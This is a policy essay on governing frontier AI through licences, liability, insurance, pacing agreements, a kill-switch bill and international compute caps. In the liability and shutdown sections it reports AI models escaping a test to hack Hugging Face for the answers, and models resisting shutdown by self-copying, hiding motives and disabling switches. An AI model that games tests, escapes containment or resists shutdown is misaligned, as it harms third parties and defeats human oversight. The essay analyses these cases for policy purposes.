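Many of these models come from China, where an American regulator has no authority. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country. TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would make developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu take part. It also notes that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, believes security comes from broad access. The US could ban American companies from selling or hosting unapproved Chinese models. That would keep the models out of most American businesses, but hackers could still download them.

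David Sacks adds that the delay would give China an advantage. He calls a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and warns that it would "create long queues" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune counters in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true of aviation and medicine, but companies in those industries can wait longer than AI developers can. Amodei himself notes in his essay that a new medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and argues for faster approvals there.

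Under Hassabis's plan, the review would take at most 30 days. A delay of that length would hardly threaten American developers' lead, provided that the body met its deadline. A longer wait might be worthwhile if the most dangerous capabilities appear first in American models, because it would give hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare. This argument weakens as foreign developers catch up. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model in the same month, the wait will have given American users very little protection.

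### Does the state know enough?

In 2023, Toner and Fist thought that licences for training were premature because regulators knew little about frontier AI, best practices for managing its risks were immature, and there was no agreed set of tests. They proposed that the government first require developers to register their models and share information, so that a small office could build the expertise for stricter rules later.

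Some of that expertise now exists at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If so, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that the Commerce Secretary's letter treated as a security concern. The government may have had information that it didn't share with Anthropic. But CAISI's expertise doesn't help much if the officials who decide don't rely on it.

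The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a rival plan from OpenAI for explaining how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure danger, set thresholds or qualify assessors. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and says lawmakers could begin with lighter rules. Even a well-staffed regulator would still face the question of whether the available tests can show that a model is safe.

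Amodei also writes that, in Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, the items on a fixed list of requirements that turn out to matter little may take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A statutory list is much harder to revise than a company's policy. This favours a law that names the risks and leaves the tests to people who can revise them quickly. In Hassabis's plan those people would work for the standards body, and in Anthropic's they would mostly work for the developers and their evaluators. But whoever chooses the tests gains discretion, which critics worried about capture want to limit.

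### Constitutional limits in the United States

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak, called prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected, act within a short fixed time, and leave the final decision to a court, which had to rule promptly.

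Whether this applies to AI models depends on whether releasing one is speech. A model that breaks into computers seems more like a machine than a film, and the state licenses many machines. But people also use models to write and read, and publishing a model's weights resembles publishing software code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was a prior restraint, but the full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

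The Fable order raised a related First Amendment question. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation, and that a separate sanctions law protects "informational materials". Both reflect First Amendment values. The plaintiff in the June lawsuit argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

If courts treated models as speech, a rule requiring developers to prove their models safe would be hard to defend, because *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. The court-based version of Anthropic's plan would be easier to defend, since the agency would have to prove a violation to a judge. A licence requirement for publishing weights would probably face a stronger challenge than one for running a commercial service, although approval before release matters most for published weights. Lawmakers could reduce the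 legal risk by limiting any review to specific dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, and by barring officials from judging a model by the opinions in its output.

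## Make developers pay for the harm they cause

Liability lets a developer release a model without permission, but makes it pay if the model causes harm. Some lawyers and economists prefer this to requiring a regulator's approval because the developer, which knows the model best, chooses the precautions. A regulator may require an expensive test that reveals little, whereas a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend its money where it prevents the most harm.

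In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main means of governing AI. He was replying to three scholars, among them Markus Anderljung and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who thought liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place.

### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue those who harm them. In most accident cases, victims must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Someone injured in an attack planned with an AI model might have to show that the developer skipped a test that a careful company would have run. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person who blasts dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger. Both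 must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were, because their activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even with reasonable care.

Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, even if its model kills people. It has reason to take the precautions a court would look for, but little reason to invent new ones or to hold back a model that is still dangerous after the usual tests. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents would be worth taking.

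The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislators. It would make developers strictly liable if a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did over $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, even if someone else had modified the model. The institute's main argument against relying on negligence is that the companies control the evidence about design, training and safety decisions.

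### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A developer that wants to minimise its costs takes a precaution when it costs less than the expected liability it removes. Expected liability is the probability of the harm multiplied by the amount the developer would have to pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident for which the developer would owe $10 billion from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution removes $10 million of expected liability a year, so the developer takes it.

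The formula fails when the harm is greater than the developer can pay. If a developer has assets worth *A* and its model causes harm *H* with probability *p*, the developer expects to pay *p* times the smaller of *A* and *H*. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay in full "judgment-proof".

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer has only $50 billion to pay with, it expects to pay $50 million a year, or 5% of the expected harm. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25 million. If the precaution cost $200 million a year, it would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would lose money by taking it.

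The developer also gains nothing from making the catastrophe smaller unless it brings the harm below $50 billion, which is all it has to lose. Reducing the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would prevent $900 billion of damage, but the developer would still lose everything.

A negligence rule can work slightly better in this situation. A developer that takes the precaution a court expects is not liable, so it would spend up to $50 million on that precaution, compared with $25 million under strict liability. But this works only if a court could later tell that the developer had skipped it.

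A catastrophe could cost trillions of dollars. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Even the leading developers might be unable to pay much of such a bill. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, but much of that value depends on future profits, which might disappear after a catastrophe. Shareholders would not have to cover the shortfall, because they can lose only what they have invested.

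### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. This would make the developer pay while it still can.

In the example, the developer doesn't pay for $950 million of the harm it can expect to cause each year. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million in damage. If courts added $9.5 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay another $950 million a year. It would then face the full cost of the risk, and the $200 million precaution would be worth taking if it also halved the chance of the smaller accident.

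The proposal depends on how common near misses are. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance each year, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer doesn't have. Weil accepts this limit in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he writes that his approach can deter only large incidents associated with more likely small ones. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without fixing the flaw behind them, so the damages would have to depend on how closely the risks of small and large accidents are connected.

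American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 95 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court considered the harm that the defendant's scheme might have caused as well as the harm it did. But no court has yet applied that reasoning to a catastrophe that an AI model might have caused.

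In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the test's answers. This is the kind of case Weil has in mind. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the summer's breakouts caused no substantial harm. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. A lawsuit for compensation alone might recover little, because the direct damage was small.

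### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer can pay when they can't. Weil would make the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard. If the developer in the example had to carry $500 billion of cover, a fair premium for this one risk would be $500 million a year. Halving the risk would save $250 million in premiums, which is more than the precaution costs.

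This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution and lowers the premium when it has. Otherwise the premium is a fixed cost, and the developer may become less careful because the insurer will pay for an accident (moral hazard). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' monitoring, conditions and safety research more than make up for moral hazard. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund the research.

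The insurance market is far smaller than the example requires. OpenAI has reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and CSIS finds that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A developer with $50 billion could pay such sums itself, so requiring it to buy the policies now on sale would hardly change its decisions about catastrophic risk.

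Ordinary insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. Standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. State regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation. Some approved exclusions are not in use. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. In July, the body that drafts the standard wording confirmed it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

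Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They usually set premiums from past claims, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. A single flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of customers at once. Insurers can't see how a company uses AI or what safeguards it really has. Restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos are even harder to judge, because underwriters can't examine them.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated and that a market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its record and concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers improve their security. This is a serious warning for AI, because cyber insurers fell short even though they had many claims to learn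 from.

Trout's remedy is to require developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that couldn't lose business to a more lenient rival. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which add no outside money or scrutiny.

### Industry pools and shared liability

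The specialised insurer could be a mutual, meaning that its customers own it. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar mutual for frontier developers, partly because it could pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Its members would also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, although they might be reluctant to show their rivals what they know. Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs.

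Friedman, a law student, goes further and proposes shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay in full, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. State funds that pay the customers of failed insurers work in a similar way.

Suppose five developers have $50 billion each. Together they could pay $250 billion, so the expected payment for the risk in the example rises from $50 million to $250 million a year. The developer that creates the risk still expects to pay only $50 million, and its four rivals expect to pay the other $200 million, which gives them a reason to check its work, share safety tools with it or demand an audit. Halving the risk would save the five companies $125 million a year, so they might agree to a $100 million precaution that the developer would not have taken alone, but not to the $200 million one.

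Friedman recognises that a company may take more risks if others will pay for its mistakes. His main safeguard is that they pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money. He would also divide the bill according to risk, estimated from factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its AI revenue. These factors mostly measure size, so a large developer's share might not fall even if it became much more careful.

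Sharing the cost would also give competitors a reason to coordinate, and Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to make clear that they may. Andrew Ferguson's warning about "moat digging" applies here too.

### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the best-known American system for paying for an industrial catastrophe. Private insurers had been unwilling to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. As CSIS describes the system, it has three layers:

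1. Each nuclear operator carries private insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that cover, the whole industry pays into a second layer after the accident.
3. The federal government stands behind both.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar kind of liability for AI developers. It would be strict, capped, and exclusive, so victims would sue the developer and not other companies involved. Developers would have to carry insurance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance on the nuclear model.

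The effect on the calculation depends on the liability cap. CSIS describes an industry sketch of an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. If the two layers came to $30 billion and the law capped liability there, the expected payment in the example would be $30 million a year, down from $50 million under strict liability alone. Victims would be surer of getting some money quickly, but the developer would have less reason to prevent the catastrophe. The federal layer would help victims too, but taxpayers would pay for it. To improve deterrence, the cap would have to be well above what a single developer could pay, and the industry would have to fund most of it.

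Nuclear accidents are also easier to insure than harm from AI. The US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places under one federal regulator. A flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, and a law would have to define which of those losses counted as one event. Nuclear operators also need a licence as well as insurance, and Trout himself does not consider liability a substitute for regulation.

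### What legislators have done

Recent laws and bills more often offer developers protection from lawsuits than make it easier to sue them. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls such protection the carrot, ordinary lawsuits the stick, and schemes that compensate victims without assigning fault the net. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if a private body certifies them.

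The most generous protection was in a bill that OpenAI supported, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths caused with a biological weapon, if they followed a published safety protocol, released a report on the model, and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would have paid nothing for harm caused by its carelessness.

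| Measure | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Common rules for compensating victims | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Treats software and AI systems as products | Adopted in 2024 |
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Enacted in 2025 |
| California SB 813 | An audit can help reduce liability | Signed in September 2026 |
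| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Independent verification counts as evidence in civil cases | Signed in June 2026; pilot from July 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Creates no new right for private citizens to sue | Enacted in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield for developers that publish safety documents | Introduced in February 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Courts presume that verified systems are not liable | In committee in August 2026 |

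California's SB 813 originally offered much stronger protection from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave certified models civil immunity. Ohio's bill would let a victim overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier, or concealed a material risk.

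Developers could shop around for a lenient auditor here too, which Weil compares to the way banks chose credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and police their independence. That addresses financial ties, but not shopping around among licensed verifiers. CSIS's report was sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers.

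None of the measures in the table requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's model bill doesn't either, although according to its findings, the people harmed could not absorb such losses or insure against them. The bill would therefore not narrow the gap between a developer's assets and the cost of the harm.

### Proving causation, and misuse by others

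Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they must still prove that its model caused the harm. Suppose a group makes a biological weapon with the help of a chatbot, several textbooks and a trained biologist. A court would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed, perhaps without the group's records. If victims could prove causation in only one in five such cases, the developer's expected payment in the example would fall from $50 million to $10 million.

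Lawmakers could make it easier for victims to win when it is unclear whether a model contributed to the harm, either by requiring developers to keep usage records or by making the developer prove that its model did not contribute. Records would help with models that run on a developer's own servers, but not with models that others run from published weights. The model bill makes every frontier developer that built or modified a model liable for the full amount and lets them divide the cost afterwards. This rule helps victims when several companies worked on the same model, but not when nobody can tell whether a model was involved.

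Critics also think it is unfair to make a developer pay for a crime that someone else chose to commit. The Cato Institute, writing about securities violations, argues that lawyers and regulators would pursue the AI company instead of the guilty user because the company could pay more. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who warns that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce.

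The objection is persuasive for everyday misuse, where the user can often pay and could easily have behaved better. It is weaker for a mass-casualty attack, because terrorists can't compensate thousands of victims and lawsuits won't deter them, while the developer may be the only company able to add safeguards. The model bill applies only to catastrophes, so it would not expose developers to the many ordinary claims Cowen describes. But it also exempts companies that deploy someone else's model, even if they have removed its safeguards, and leaves victims to sue them under existing law.

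### Harm that no payment can repair

The article in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe. Supporters of liability can reply that it is meant to prevent harm by making developers fear the bill. That reply is persuasive for accidents that would leave the developer solvent and the courts working. But a larger legal bill gives a developer no further reason to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy both the company and the courts.

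An economic model by Chen gives some support to both sides. In the model, making companies pay more than the full amount of ordinary losses can improve safety, which is similar to Weil's treatment of near misses. But when a company can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce the best result, and rules that limit those risks directly can do better.

Weil also concedes, in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability doesn't cover the pressure one developer puts on others. A company that pushes ahead may lead its rivals to move faster and take less care, but no court could sensibly hold it liable for their accidents.

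The Common Dreams article proposes combining liability with a federal licence and an enforceable power to pause training or deployment. It would also make executives personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings. Neither companies nor their executives could pay for a catastrophe, but the threat of prison applies to executives regardless of their wealth.

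## Slow, cap or halt development

Licences and liability would let a developer keep building more capable models if it passes the review or can pay for the harm. Some people who think AI is advancing too fast want to limit the advance itself. Their proposals range from a joint slowdown by competing developers to a worldwide ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that building it is safe.

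### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. An employees' letter of July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), writing in Law360, describe the essay as a call for the industry to slow capability development until research on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) can catch up.

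The argument for slowing down together is that a developer that slows down alone will fall behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a race in which each company wants to slow down, or claims to, but can't because the others would overtake it. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured a slower pace, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

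According to the news agency ANI (2026), Amodei's essay sets out three steps:

1. Developers let third-party evaluators work inside their companies.
2. Developers coordinate the pace of progress with one another.
3. Countries cooperate globally.

A company can take the first step by itself. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second requires competitors to make an agreement that may be illegal, which is why Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver.

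The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever the reason. If two AI developers agreed not to release better models until next year, their customers would get worse products than they would have under competition, and a court might treat the agreement as a cut in output. Companies and executives can face criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

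Authorities have already acted against companies that agreed to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protects it, but that difference may not help them in an American court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and said that objections to competition itself should be addressed to Congress.

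The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them, but that would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. A dependable antitrust waiver would probably need an act of Congress. The act could let developers agree on how fast to scale up training while forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. Without such limits, a joint slowdown could become the "moat digging" that Andrew Ferguson warned about.

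Even with a waiver, the companies would need a way to check that none of them was cheating on an agreement, and it would not bind developers that refused to join.

### Power to shut a model down

Pacing depends on the companies' consent. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let a federal official act without that consent. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. Like the other federal bills on frontier AI, it had not become law by late November and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends.

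The bill covers companies that sell access to an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the system from running and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
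- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

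This power is more orderly than the one the government used against Fable 5, because officials would have to identify an incident and report to Congress. It is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text would let officials act only after an incident has happened. A jailbreak that researchers reported, as in the Fable case, would probably not count as an incident.

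The bill might not cover the case that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models got out, since the bill defines red teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way.

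Semafor notes that a clever model might resist a shutdown by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and people have already caught models trying all three. A company can reliably turn off only the copies on computers it controls.

The shutdown actions listed in the bill all concern systems in use, so a developer under an order could presumably keep training its next model. That fits the sponsors' aims. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Moran says, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should".

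### Limits on automated AI research

Developers are trying to automate the work of their own researchers. If they succeed, better AI would speed up research, which would produce better AI, and so on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that this loop could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They cite forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

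*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes several ways to limit automated AI research. A rule could apply to training, for instance by capping code at 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score low on tests of AI research skills. It could apply to use, with automatic filters that check prompts and answers for AI research. Or it could apply to the chips, which would run only models on an approved list.

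None of these measures is ready. Testers can't yet establish a model's full capabilities, so a low score might only mean that they didn't find the right prompt. Users can disguise research to get it past a filter. Locking chips to approved models resembles the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. The limit on code would also be expensive, because it would weaken the programming assistants that many businesses already use.

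Timing matters for every stricter proposal because a secret project now needs both chips and rare human experts, who might disclose it. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project will need only the chips.

### Three proposals for international limits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Countries would agree on a threshold of training computation above which every model, civilian or military, needs oversight. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold. They would also test each model above it at intervals during development, and could ask the developer for a safety case. If they found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the model's development. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management.

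A developer could therefore train a model of any size if it satisfied the institutes, so this is closer to an approval regime than a cap. Its value depends on whether the institutes' tests can detect the danger.

MIRI's draft treaty doesn't depend on such tests in the same way, because it sets a limit in advance. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The draft divides training runs by size:

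1. Below 10²² operations, anyone may train without permission.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
3. Above 10²⁴, the draft prohibits training.

Additional training of existing models has a lower cap of 10²³ operations. The main cap is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the main cap by mid-2025, all of which people could keep using. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a ban for four proposals, with starting points ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so there is no agreed view of where the danger begins.

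The third proposal, a statement from late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. It gives no threshold, and nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so governments would have to turn the statement into something like MIRI's draft before they could enforce it.

| | Conditional treaty | MIRI's draft | Superintelligence statement |
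|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Oversight above a threshold; no figure yet | No training above 10²⁴ operations | No superintelligence |
| Exemptions | None for an international laboratory, unlike some earlier proposals | Possible for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other safe uses | None |
| Enforcement | Each country pauses unacceptable models on its territory | Sanctions, then other ways to disrupt the project | Left to governments |
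| Condition for going ahead | The safety institutes accept the model | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" |

### When a halt would end

Scher and colleagues say their conditions for lifting the restrictions are open to debate, and expect that a halt could last decades. Finke compares possible conditions for ending a halt by how accurately they track the danger, how easily countries can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country and whether earlier treaties have used them.

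Conditions for ending a halt that are easy to check tend to be poor measures of the danger. Everyone can tell when a fixed period is over, but its end doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and developers might spend the time preparing to race as soon as it ends. Progress in safety research is a better measure, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough. A period without serious accidents is easy to check, but the models in use during a halt would be the weaker ones, so their record would be little evidence about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could even cause accidents on purpose.

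Finke recommends a treaty that lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries can't agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier by giving four months' notice and citing extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so the treaty's members would have time to respond if a country outside it started building.

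Arms control treaties have included similar withdrawal clauses, with mixed results. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't accept that it has left. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

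His plan is easier to sign than a halt of unknown length, but it gives an advantage to any country that wants to resume, which could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. MIRI's draft instead favors a country that wants to keep the cap. The United States and China could each veto changes to the limits, even after the other had decided that the cap was no longer necessary.

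### How fast a small cluster could break the cap

The draft would require countries to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller groups could stay where they are, without monitoring.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the 16 chips would perform 6.33 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. To reach the cap they would need

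10²⁴ ÷ (6.33 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

That margin is comfortable, since few people would wait five years for a model that others had surpassed long before. But the same chips would reach the 10²³ cap on additional training in six months, and could pass the 10²² reporting threshold in 18 days. Scher and colleagues estimate "around one week" for the reporting threshold, which assumes that the chips run at almost full speed. The 16-chip limit therefore protects the ban on large new models much better than it protects the other two rules.

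### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that declared data centres are not used for anything forbidden, that new chips go only to declared data centres, and that no large group of older chips stays hidden.

They think the first task is manageable. Inspectors could work on site, watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole building.

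The second task is also realistic because few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan's status complicates diplomacy, but the island already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

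The third task is the hardest. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. Satellites can usually detect a data centre with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. In one study, an automatic classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the same threshold, and missed every smaller one.

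The table combines their findings about visibility with the calculation above, again at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents in one place | How visible they are if nobody tries to hide them | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's draft would not require monitoring | 5 years |
| 100 | Fit in a 12-metre container, with ordinary cooling units | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
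| 10,000 | Mostly visible from satellites | 3 days |

A project could therefore break the cap within a month in a building that looks like many others. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than public researchers, and a million-dollar reward might persuade an electrician to report one.

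Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous with 2025 methods, so reaching it would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, which gives inspectors much longer to find it. Imperfect detection is tolerable because of the gap between the cap and the dangerous level, so anything that narrows this gap weakens the treaty.

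### Better methods and scattered chips

Better training methods make a cap on training computation less protective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ cap would match today's 10²⁶ runs after a little over four years. To keep the same protection, countries would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to one within about two and a half years. After that, they would have to look for dangerous training on home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

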